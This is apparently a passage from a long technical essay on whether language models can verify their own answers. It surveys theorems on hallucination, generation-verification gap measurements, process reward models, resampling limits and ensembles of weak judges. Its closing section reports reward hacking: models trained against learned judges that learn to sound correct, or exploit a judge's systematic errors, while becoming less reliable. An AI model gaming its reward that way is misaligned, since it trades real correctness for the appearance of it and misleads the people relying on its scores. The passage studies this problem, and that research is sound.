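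Misclassifications have several causes. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) connected errors about such facts to the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has finished only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Other errors occur because the model is too simple. A model that sees only the last two words can't tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind". If half of its prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time. Errors also occur because some problems are too hard to compute. If no program can tell the true decryption of a secret message from a random one, a calibrated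 model that tries to answer will nearly always be wrong.

The theorem also means that a calibrated model with few errors must do well on Is-It-Valid. If 4% of its birthday answers are wrong and δ is 1 percentage point, it can misclassify at most about 2.8% of the test items. This counts against the idea that a language model could generate text with no ability to judge it, because the probabilities it uses to write also separate valid texts from random errors.

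However, that ability may be of little use for catching the model's own mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right date a probability of 70% and one wrong date 30%. On Is-It-Valid it accepts both dates and rejects the other 363, so it misclassifies only about 0.14% of the test. But it gives that same wrong date as its answer 30% of the time. An assessor that filters a model's answers has to reject such errors, and a good score on random errors doesn't show that it can.

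On most tests, a model gains little from judging its own answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always has a better expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is right with probability $c$ expects $c-9(1-c)$ points from answering, which is more than zero only if $c$ exceeds 0.9. To score well under this rule, a model has to judge its answer before giving it.

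### Producing valid answers without knowing the rule

A model that may choose what to produce can avoid errors with much less knowledge than a calibrated model, which has to cover the whole range of its training data. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies this through a game between an adversary and a learner. The adversary secretly picks a "language", which can be any infinite set of strings or numbers, from a list that the learner knows. It then reveals the language's members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. The learner sees no examples of non-members and gets no feedback on its guesses.

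In the older version of the game, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner has to name the language, and it succeeds if its guess is always correct from some point on. Gold proved that this is impossible even for some simple lists of languages. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists allow it, and very few do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked the learner only to produce new members of the language. They proved that it can eventually do so without error for every countable list, meaning one whose languages can be numbered first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends.

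The example uses sequences of whole numbers with equal steps. Some start at a certain number and go up forever, and others go on forever in both directions. Suppose the learner sees 7 and 10. It can safely produce 13, 16 and 19, because any of these sequences that contains 7 and 10 must have a step of 1 or 3, and so contains those numbers too.

Naming the sequence is impossible. The adversary starts with 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "everything from 0 up". The learner has to guess this at some point, since it might be true. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. If this goes on forever, the adversary reveals every whole number, so the right answer is the sequence that runs in both directions, but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

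Longer lists require a more careful method. The first language that fits the examples might contain the true one plus many other strings. Examples from the true language would never rule it out, so a learner that adopted it could go on producing errors forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner instead looks for a language that fits the examples and lies inside every earlier language on the list that fits. At each step it considers one more language and produces a string from the last one on the list so far that passes this test. Eventually the true language passes, and every later one that passes lies inside it, so the learner's strings are all valid from then on.

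The learner never detects when it has reached that point. It also gives up breadth to stay valid, since its strings may come from an ever smaller part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this loss of breadth is necessary, and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) took up the question. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas found that for many collections of languages, a learner that goes beyond its examples must either produce invalid strings or miss part of the language.

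*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers learners that may keep making errors forever, as long as the errors stay below a set rate. Raising that rate makes more collections of languages learnable, but some uncountable collections remain unlearnable whatever rate is allowed.

### Detecting errors requires examples of errors

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) adds a judge to this game. The judge sees members of the true language, as before, and can check whether any given string is among a language model's outputs. It must determine whether all of the model's outputs are valid. The paper proves that the judge can do this from valid examples alone only for lists on which a learner could also identify the language. Judging in this sense is therefore as hard as identifying the language, and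 it is usually impossible even when a learner can produce valid strings.

In one half of the proof, a judge that can identify the true language detects errors by searching the model's outputs for one outside that language. In the other half, a learner uses the judge to identify the language. The learner treats each candidate language as if it were a model's output and uses the judge to check it for errors. Candidates that include anything outside the true language fail this check, and candidates that lack some of its members eventually conflict with the examples.

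In the number-sequence example, suppose a model produces every whole number, positive and negative. It makes errors if the true sequence starts at 0, but none if the sequence extends forever in both directions. The adversary can use the same strategy as before, revealing 0, 1, 2 and so on until the judge declares that the model makes errors, then revealing −1 and waiting for the judge to declare it again. If the adversary repeats this with −2, −3 and so on, the true sequence extends in both directions, and the judge wrongly declares infinitely often that the model makes errors.

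Labelled errors remove the difficulty. If the adversary must go through every string and label it valid or invalid, the judge can look for an invalid string that the model produces. If one exists, its label will eventually appear. Otherwise, the judge never makes a false accusation. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this works for every countable list.

| Task | From valid examples alone | With labelled errors as well |
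|---|---|---|
| Produce new valid strings | Possible for every countable list | Possible for every countable list |
| Name the language | Possible for few lists | Possible for every countable list |
| Decide whether a model makes errors | Possible for the same few lists | Possible for every countable list |

This is a strong result about what a judge needs, but the successful judge only looks up errors after somebody else has labelled them, which most people would not call judging. An assessor for new research would have to extend what it learned from old errors to new ones, as engineers hope when they train separate models on labelled mistakes. The task also differs from judging a single answer, because one error anywhere in a model's infinite output changes the correct verdict. A judge with only valid examples could label any single string "invalid" until it appeared among them, and its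 verdict would eventually be correct. But that judge would reject every new truth until somebody else had confirmed it.

### Unlimited examples and real models

Kalai and colleagues showed that if a model trained on valid texts alone makes few errors, it must be able to judge validity, while Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner produces valid strings without being able to tell what else is valid. Both results can hold because only the first requires breadth. A learner that has seen 7 and 10 can produce 13, 16, 19 and so on forever without knowing whether 4 belongs. A calibrated model has to produce 4 as often as it appears in the training data, so it has to judge whether 4 belongs. A model can therefore avoid errors with little judgement by abstaining or keeping to a narrow range of safe answers, but a system meant to do original research can do neither.

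Actual language models also learn from more than valid examples. Their training text includes corrections, negative reviews and arguments about why a proof fails, all of which label errors to some extent. Reinforcement learning with an answer key labels many more errors. So the impossibility result is no reason to expect judgement to lag behind production on problems with a key. It has more force for problems where nobody can reliably label the wrong answers.

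The theorems leave out much of what engineers would need for a forecast. The learners in the game have unlimited time, examples and network size. Their adversary picks the worst possible order of examples, although Karbasi and colleagues say that their results carry over to randomly drawn examples. Results about NP also concern the hardest cases as problems grow, while a real model faces problems of limited length, many of them easier than the worst case. Kalai and colleagues' theorem does apply to finite models and average error rates, but it takes the misclassification rate as given and doesn't predict how that rate falls with more data or a larger network. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a judge needs, and whether it could still succeed if some labels were wrong.

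## Does a model's judgement of its answers improve as the model grows?

The theorems don't predict how a model's judgement changes with size, so researchers have to measure it. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could partly predict whether their own answers would be right, and Saunders and colleagues compared models' skill at writing answers with their skill at judging and criticising them. Later experiments on many more models suggest that a larger model is usually a better judge of a fixed set of answers, but often gains no more than a smaller one from judging its own.

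### What filtering adds

Accuracy is a poor measure of a verifier, because one that accepts every answer scores 90% when 90% of the answers are right.

The generation-verification gap avoids this problem by measuring how much accuracy improves when the verdicts are used to filter answers. A model answers each question many times, and a verifier, which may be the same model, accepts or rejects each answer. The gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers, so a verifier that accepts everything has a gap of zero.

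Let $p$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the verifier's true acceptance rate and $f$ its false acceptance rate. Correct answers that pass the filter make up a share $pt$ of all answers, and wrong ones that pass make up $(1-p)f$. The accuracy after filtering is therefore

$$A=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

and the gap is $A-p$. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, however good its verifier is. Researchers therefore also use the relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement:

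$$\frac{A-p}{1-p}=\frac{p(t-f)}{f+p(t-f)}$$

Suppose a verifier filters the answers of two models, accepting 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones.

| Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 27 points | 44% |
| 80% | 92% | 12 points | 62% |

The verifier is equally good in both rows, but with the stronger model it looks worse on the gap and better on the relative gap. The relative gap rises because the right-hand side of the formula increases with $p$ whenever the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A relative gap that rises as models grow might therefore only mean that the models answer more questions correctly.

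### Larger models judge the same answers better

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formalised the gap and measured it in seven families of base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model gave 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once.

The researchers tried several ways of asking for a verdict. One compared the probabilities that the model gave to the words "Correct" and "Incorrect". In others, the model wrote a short justification and then a verdict or a score from 1 to 10, or compared answers in pairs as in a knockout tournament. With the scores, the relative gap on school mathematics problems rose with the amount of computation that had gone into training the model. The gap itself showed no clear trend. The results for the Qwen-2 family, keeping answers that scored at least 8, show both patterns:

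| Parameters | Correct before filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 points | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 points | 14.3% |

(Song and colleagues calculated the relative gap for each question and then averaged, so dividing the columns gives slightly different figures.)

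Most of the rise in the last column could come from better answers alone. If a verifier always accepted correct answers 1.2 times as often as wrong ones, and all questions were equally hard, the formula would give relative gaps of about 9%, 13% and 14% at the accuracies of the three larger models. These are close to the measured gaps. Only the smallest model's measured gap is well below the value the formula would give. So the trend doesn't establish that the larger models were better judges.

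A second experiment answers this objection. Song and colleagues kept the model that produced the answers fixed and changed only the verifier, using models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. Every verifier therefore judged the same correct answers and the same mistakes, so a larger gap had to come from better verdicts. The gap grew with the verifier's training computation. This is good evidence that making base models larger improved their judgement, without any training aimed at it.

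When the researchers instead kept the verifier the same and made the generator larger, the gap shrank. They attribute this to larger generators making errors that are harder to detect. That may be right, but the gap also shrinks when a generator is already accurate and has little room to improve, so we can't tell from this result alone how much each cause contributed.

These numbers depend heavily on how the model is asked to judge its answers. When the models compared the probabilities of "Correct" and "Incorrect", and only the best-rated fifth of the answers were kept, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model gained 7.4 points while the 14-billion-parameter model lost 5.6. In the full results from Song and colleagues, the smallest Qwen-2 model gained 4.6 points under one way of asking and lost 6.6 under another, although they cite it as an example of their conclusion that small models can't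 improve themselves by filtering. The trend in the relative gap was also missing from two of the three instruction-trained model families they checked.

Different ways of asking a model to check its answers also catch different errors. When the researchers kept only answers that passed three kinds of check, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 for each kind alone. Testing a model with only one kind of check therefore understates how well it can judge its answers.

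### An easy check helps only if the model can do it

Mathematical puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check are a natural place to look for large gains. Song and colleagues used 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Checking a completed grid means confirming that each row, column and two-by-two square contains the numbers 1 to 4, and that the original numbers are unchanged.

Most models gained nothing from filtering their own answers to the puzzles. Filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to about 26%, and that of the largest Llama-3.1 model from 1.7% to about 7%. But the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 lost accuracy, so size didn't guarantee a gain.

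Song and colleagues suggest that their models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in their training text but very little checked Sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing their results and haven't tested it. If they are right, how well a language model checks an answer depends less on the number of steps in the check than on whether the model has learned to carry them out.

### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

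As a model grows, it becomes a better judge, but it also produces different errors. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects by having each of 15 models judge answers from all 15. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The problems covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning about written passages. For most problems, the researchers selected four correct and four wrong answers from each model, so a judge couldn't do well by accepting everything from a strong model.

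The verifiers accepted most correct answers regardless of their source, but their ability to reject wrong answers depended heavily on which model wrote them. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1 8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false acceptance rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

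A rise in the false acceptance rate from 0.32 to 0.83 nearly cancels the benefit of filtering. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers. Filtering raises accuracy to about 92% if the verifier also accepts 32% of the wrong answers, but only to about 82% if it accepts 83% of them.

Zhou and colleagues examined the wrong answers to find out why. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other errors visible on the surface. Strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Such a solution can look sound at every later step, so a verifier has to notice what is missing near the beginning. The researchers also used another language model to look for surface errors across many answers, and it found fewer as the generators became stronger.

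On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct answers, while their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. In their written reasoning, verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, which suggests that they rejected some correct answers because their own were wrong. On the harder problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

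A verifier that works this way has to solve the problem anyway, so it loses much of the advantage that checking is supposed to have over solving. It should also get better at judging as it gets better at solving, and on average the verifiers did. Zhou and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, for which random guessing scores 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 65%, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it barely rose.

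The plateau matters for forecasts because a general AI would need judgement most on hard problems. It is weaker evidence about current systems, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far from the strongest model now available. Zhou and colleagues found that their main trends also held for models trained to reason at length and for a larger open model with 235 billion parameters, although extended reasoning helped verifiers and changed how well they detected errors.

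When models are combined, a strong model that filters answers can make up for much of a smaller generator's disadvantage. On a set of 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 model outscored its 9-billion-parameter version by 10.3 percentage points. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of both, the gap fell to 2.5 points, because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to remove. With strong generators, however, GPT-4o helped little more than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, and neither helped much.

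### Why judging its own answers may not help a stronger model

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) asked whether better problem-solvers gain more from judging their own answers. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, ranging from logic puzzles to factual questions. They compared how models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. They measured the gap defined above, and confirmed on 144 pairs of models that this gap predicts the gain when a model keeps answering until the verifier accepts an answer.

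Among the 21 models trained further after learning to predict text, larger ones judged answers more accurately. But the models that solved more problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and filtering their answers by these judgements helped them no more than it helped weaker models. The gains from filtering were larger when models judged answers from other model families. A model's judgement can thus improve considerably with size without becoming more useful for catching its own errors.

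Lu and colleagues note that their results seem to conflict with Song and colleagues' *Mind the Gap*, where self-judgement appeared to improve with scale, and point out that the earlier paper tested older models. Much of the conflict comes from the papers' different measures. Song and colleagues found their trend in the relative gap, while the plain gap, which Lu and colleagues used, showed no clear trend in the older models either.

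Lu and colleagues propose that the strongest models gain so little from a separate check because they already check their work while writing it. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The model families that rarely used such phrases gained more. This fits the proposal, but the families differ in many other ways, and a phrase like "wait" doesn't prove that the model would have changed a wrong answer.

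Another possible cause is that models favour reasoning like their own. The researchers measured how similar different models' solutions were and found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled theirs. When the verifier and the model it checked came from different families, the gain from filtering fell as the similarity increased. A model's solutions are most similar to its own, so it should be especially poor at catching its own mistakes.

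These explanations have different consequences for Harth's argument that language models lack an assessor. If a model checks its reasoning as it writes, its judgement already contributes to its answers, and a small gap at the end hides that ability. If it approves its own mistakes because they look familiar, it lacks an important kind of judgement. Both may be true of the same model. A verifier from another model family could help distinguish them, because any errors it catches are ones the first model's own checking missed.

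Further training can improve a model's reasoning while worsening its judgement of its own answers. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after training aimed at reasoning. The trained models solved problems better but were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and they gained less from self-judgement. They also became better at judging answers from other model families, so the training can't simply have damaged their judgement. Chen and colleagues concluded that making a model better at producing answers doesn't naturally make it better at judging them, even on the same task.

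A model's bias towards its own mistakes also limits how far it can improve by learning from answers it has approved. Song and colleagues repeatedly filtered the answers that Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters gave to school mathematics problems, and trained each model on its accepted answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in small and large models.

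Over these rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to solve a problem when given a few attempts but less likely when given many. Its answers had become less varied, and on some questions it had settled on a wrong one. Filtering with an answer key prevented this loss of variety, but filtering with the 72-billion-parameter model did not. So the loss came from errors in judging, which the much larger model also made. Any system meant to improve itself without an answer key would face the same difficulty, although new problems or a different verifier could add information that was missing from these experiments.

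### Recognising facts that a model can't recall

Factual questions are a good test of whether judging needs anything besides knowledge, because someone who doesn't know the capital of a country can't work it out by checking candidates step by step. Song and colleagues tested models on 3,610 trivia questions and found almost no gain from filtering at any model size. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly but gained less than one point from filtering. They reasoned that producing and judging a factual answer depend on the same knowledge. Lu and colleagues also found smaller gains on knowledge questions than on mathematics and logic.

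*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) disputes the idea that, for facts, there can be no gap between a model's accuracy at judging proposed answers and its accuracy at producing answers. To control what the models had seen, the researchers trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text contained ten differently worded sentences about each fact. After every pass through this text, the researchers asked the models for the cure and asked whether a proposed cure was right.

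All eight models learned to judge proposed answers about invented facts before they could reliably produce the answers themselves. For most models, the gap between the two abilities shrank with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models. Recognition and unaided recall also differ in people.

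Davidson and his co-authors suggest that the earlier trivia result arose because the models had already seen the facts often enough to both produce and recognise them. This doesn't fit easily with an accuracy of 41%, although the models could have known some facts well and others not at all. A difference in method may matter more. In the trivia experiment a model judged its own wrong answers, whereas in the experiment with invented facts it judged wrong answers that the researchers supplied. A model's own wrong answers should be harder for it to reject because it has already rated them as likely.

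The same limitation applies to their tests of frontier models. Davidson and colleagues asked models from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers between 2002 and 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score only half the time. But it accepted 80% of the correct scores the researchers proposed and rejected 88% of the altered ones. The experiment doesn't show whether it would reject its own wrong scores equally well. If it did, filtering out the scores it rejected would raise the accuracy of the remaining answers from 50% to about 87%.

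Letting the models think longer left their accuracy at producing these facts, and their overall accuracy at judging them, about the same. GPT 5.4 did become more willing to accept proposed answers, including wrong ones. The lack of improvement is what one would expect if judging a fact depends mostly on what a model remembers. Longer reasoning might still help a model judge a mathematical argument.

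Size had a clearer effect. In both families, the smaller models were worse than the larger ones at judging facts, but their ability to produce facts fell even further, so the gap between the two abilities was wider. Using the gap to rank the models' judgement would therefore put them in the wrong order.

Frontier models also had trouble rejecting wrong answers that were true at a slightly different time. When asked whether a song had held a certain place in the weekly Billboard chart, they rejected a wrong song less often if it had held that place a week earlier or later. The experiment with invented facts produced a stronger form of this error. After training on a changed fact, models gave the new answer when asked for one, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Their training text had stated the new fact, but not that the old one was now false.

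Using a model from another company as the judge would avoid only some of these mistakes. On questions about share prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were each right more than 90% of the time, but they got the same questions wrong more than twice as often as chance would predict.

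## Training a separate model to judge answers and steps

A language model tends to approve its own mistakes, and models from different companies make many of the same ones. Engineers can instead train a model specifically to judge. The judges they have built differ mainly in their inputs and the source of their training labels.

| Judge | Input | Training label | Output | Main cost | Typical failure |
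|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer verifier | Problem and full solution | Whether the final answer matches the key | Probability that the solution is correct | Many sampled solutions per problem | Approves bad reasoning that ends in the right answer |
| Process reward model | Problem and solution up to a given step | Whether the step is right, or how often attempts succeed from there | A score for each step | Human labels or a great deal of sampling | Scores plausible but wrong steps highly |
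| Written verifier | Problem and solution | Whether the verdict was right | Written reasons, then a verdict | Writing a new text for every check | Misses the subtler errors of strong models |
| Combination of verifiers | Scores from many verifiers | Very few labels | One combined probability | Running dozens of models | Fails where the verifiers share a mistake |

### Scoring whole answers

OpenAI's GPT-3 models often failed at word problems that a bright middle-school student could solve. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected 8,500 such problems, each taking two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. They trained one GPT-3 model to write solutions and had it write 100 for each of the 7,500 training problems. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right. They then trained a second GPT-3 model on these 750,000 labelled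 solutions to output the probability that a solution was correct. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one to which the second model gave the highest probability.

Adding a verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With too few training problems, though, the verifier didn't help, probably because it memorised the correct answers instead of learning what good reasoning looks like. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on rough cues and didn't check solutions thoroughly.

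These problems are now too easy to challenge later models, but the experiment is still relevant to Harth's argument. The judge was the same kind of network as the generator, and its labels took almost no work to produce once the answer key existed. The labels were imperfect because a solution with two errors that cancel out counts as correct. A judge has to check the steps to catch such a solution.

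### Scoring each step

A process reward model estimates whether each step of a solution is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, turns this estimate into a reward for step $z_t$ of a solution to problem $x$:

$$r_t=\log q(z_t \text{ is correct}\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_t)$$

A step gets a reward of 0 if the judging model gives it a 100% chance of being right, and about −0.69 if it gives it a 50% chance. The model being trained therefore gets information about where its solution went wrong, whereas a single mark for the final answer penalizes the good steps of a failed solution along with the bad one.

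In 2023, Lightman and co-authors collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematics solutions. Their system used a process reward model trained on these labels and solved 78% of a representative set of problems from a hard mathematics benchmark. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes process reward models as consistently better on reasoning tasks than judges that score only whole answers, and identifies the cost of labelling as the bottleneck.

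Researchers have since found cheaper labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists sampled continuations and automated judges as alternatives to human labels. Math-Shepherd, an early sampling method, labels a step by having a model continue the solution from there several times and checking which continuations reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step might get a label of 0.75.

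Such a label measures the model's chance of success from that point, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a high label if the model usually corrects it later, and a correct step gets a low one if the model can't finish the problem from there.

Labels from a judging language model avoid this confusion. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* cites a 2025 comparison in which such labels produced better training data than sampled continuations did. But they pass on the judge's mistakes. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads only ordinary language. Lean is probably the most trustworthy of the three sources, but it can label only reasoning that someone can translate into its formal language.

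Cheaper labels haven't made these judges reliable. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that process reward models typically failed on mathematics harder than two standard benchmarks, and did worse than ordinary language models asked to criticise each step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) found that process reward models still often gave high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. It attributes this partly to training data in which most steps are correct, so a judge can do well in training by tending to give high scores.

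Most of this work concerns mathematics and similar subjects, where logic determines whether a step is valid. *PRO-Step* (2026) extends it to systems that look up documents while they reason. Its judge must also check whether the retrieved passages support each step.

### Writing out reasons before the verdict

The first answer verifiers and process reward models output a score directly. Many newer ones write a chain of thought before giving a verdict. GenPRM, which *PRO-Step* builds on, writes a rationale for each step before labelling it, so its output identifies the error as well as lowering the score. According to *LeanPRM*, RL Tango learns to write judgments of steps from rewards for whole outcomes, so it doesn't need step labels.

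Verifiers that write out their judgments do better than scoring models on some tests but not all. Zhou and colleagues cite one study in which trained written verifiers picked better answers from a set of candidates than scoring models did, and a benchmark on which the two kinds did equally well. A written verifier also takes more computation to run, since it has to generate text for every answer it checks.

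Harth's distinction between generating thoughts and assessing them is less clear for these verifiers, because they judge by writing out possible objections. Improvements in generation should therefore improve their judgment too, although stronger generators also make subtler errors for them to find.

### Why more attempts can't replace a good judge

Letting a model try more often may be easier than building a better verifier, but it also gives the verifier more wrong answers to accept. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right half the time. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the verifier accepts 9 right answers and 99 wrong ones, and an accepted answer is right about 8% of the time.

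Drawing a million answers gives more accepted ones in the same proportion. This is easiest to see if we write the filtering formula as odds, where $A$ is the accuracy of accepted answers, $p$ the model's accuracy, and $t$ and $f$ the verifier's true and false acceptance rates:

$$\frac{A}{1-A}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

The share of accepted answers that are right doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Accepting more of the right answers doesn't raise it much either. When 1% of attempts are right, a verifier that accepted every right answer would raise the share only from 8.3% to 9.2%. To reach 90%, it would have to accept only about one in a thousand wrong answers instead of one in ten.

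Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated this limit with computer programs. They had models attempt short programming tasks many times and used each task's standard tests as the verifier. Then they ran the passing programs on a much larger set of hidden tests. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers from a list. One wrong solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

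Weaker models produced more of these false successes. Some produced so many that, even with unlimited attempts, they couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison.

Extra attempts can also do harm, because a model solves the easy problems within a few attempts. Programs accepted later are mostly for hard problems, where a larger share of accepted programs are wrong. On any one problem, an accepted program is equally likely to be right whether it came on the first attempt or the hundredth. Stroebl and colleagues considered a case in which a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good. Returning a program is then worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to be right, and the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared.

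The models in these experiments date from 2024, so the numbers don't describe current systems, but the formula applies to any model. Under it, more attempts do work if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as with a proof checker. Even a model that succeeds once in a million tries will then eventually succeed. The limit matters most where no such checker exists and the model is usually wrong, as Harth expects in original research.

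### Combining weak judges

Several mediocre verifiers could get past this limit if they made different mistakes. The verifier in the example multiplies the odds that an answer is right by nine. Two such verifiers with independent errors would multiply the odds by 81. If the model is right 1% of the time, an answer that passes two verifiers is right about 45% of the time, and one that passes three is right about 88% of the time. Only about one answer in 120 passes all three, so drawing more answers does help in this case.

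Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built on this idea with a system called Weaver, which uses 33 openly available judges. Some are reward models, trained to score responses, and others are ordinary language models asked for a verdict. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, and each method then picked one of the 100.

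| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Average score of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver captured about 82% of the improvement that a perfect verifier would have brought. Its accuracy was also slightly above the 86.7% that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached with one answer per question. (The "gap" in the paper's title is the distance that remains to a perfect verifier, not the gain from filtering.)

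Averaging the scores of ten reward models did worse than taking the most common answer. The judges' success rates differ by up to 37.5 percentage points, so a good combination has to give the better ones more weight. Finding out which judges are better normally takes labelled answers, but Weaver estimates it mostly from how often the judges agree.

To see how this is possible, suppose half of the answers are right, and three judges have accuracies $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ that are the same for right and wrong answers. If their errors are independent, the first two agree with probability

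$$a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

because they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Say that the first and second judges agree on 74% of the answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Three equations with three unknowns then give accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, assuming that the judges do better than chance. Nobody had to know which answers were right. Weaver solves a larger version of this problem, with separate error rates for right and wrong answers, and uses correct labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often the generator is right.

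The calculation treats agreement between judges as a sign of accuracy, so it goes wrong when they agree because they make the same mistake. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding more judges gave diminishing returns, which they attributed to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also did poorly on a set of olympiad problems for which Llama produced very few right answers, much as the formula predicts. Three of the four main collections are multiple-choice, so some "right" answers were probably guesses.

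Running so many judges takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a small model with 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. On graduate-level science questions, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance. The compute per question fell from about 35 exaFLOPs to 1 (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), a reduction of 97%, although the paper reports 99.97%.

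Weaver is good evidence that judgement can improve a lot with few labels and no new kinds of network. But the experiments used Llama 3.3 as the generator, and it is far weaker than the best models of 2026 and makes errors that are easier to catch.

### Training against a learned judge

A judge that works well on ordinary answers can fail once a model optimises for its scores. Cobbe and colleagues saw a mild version of this when their system improved with more solutions to choose from, up to about 400 per problem, and then got worse. Each extra candidate gives a system that always takes the highest-scoring solution another chance to pick one that the verifier badly overrates. With accept-or-reject filtering, extra attempts at one problem don't change the accuracy of accepted answers.

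Reinforcement learning increases this pressure, because training changes the model in whatever way raises its score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) also says that using process reward models as the main source of reward is problematic, since models trained directly on their scores can exploit their systematic errors.

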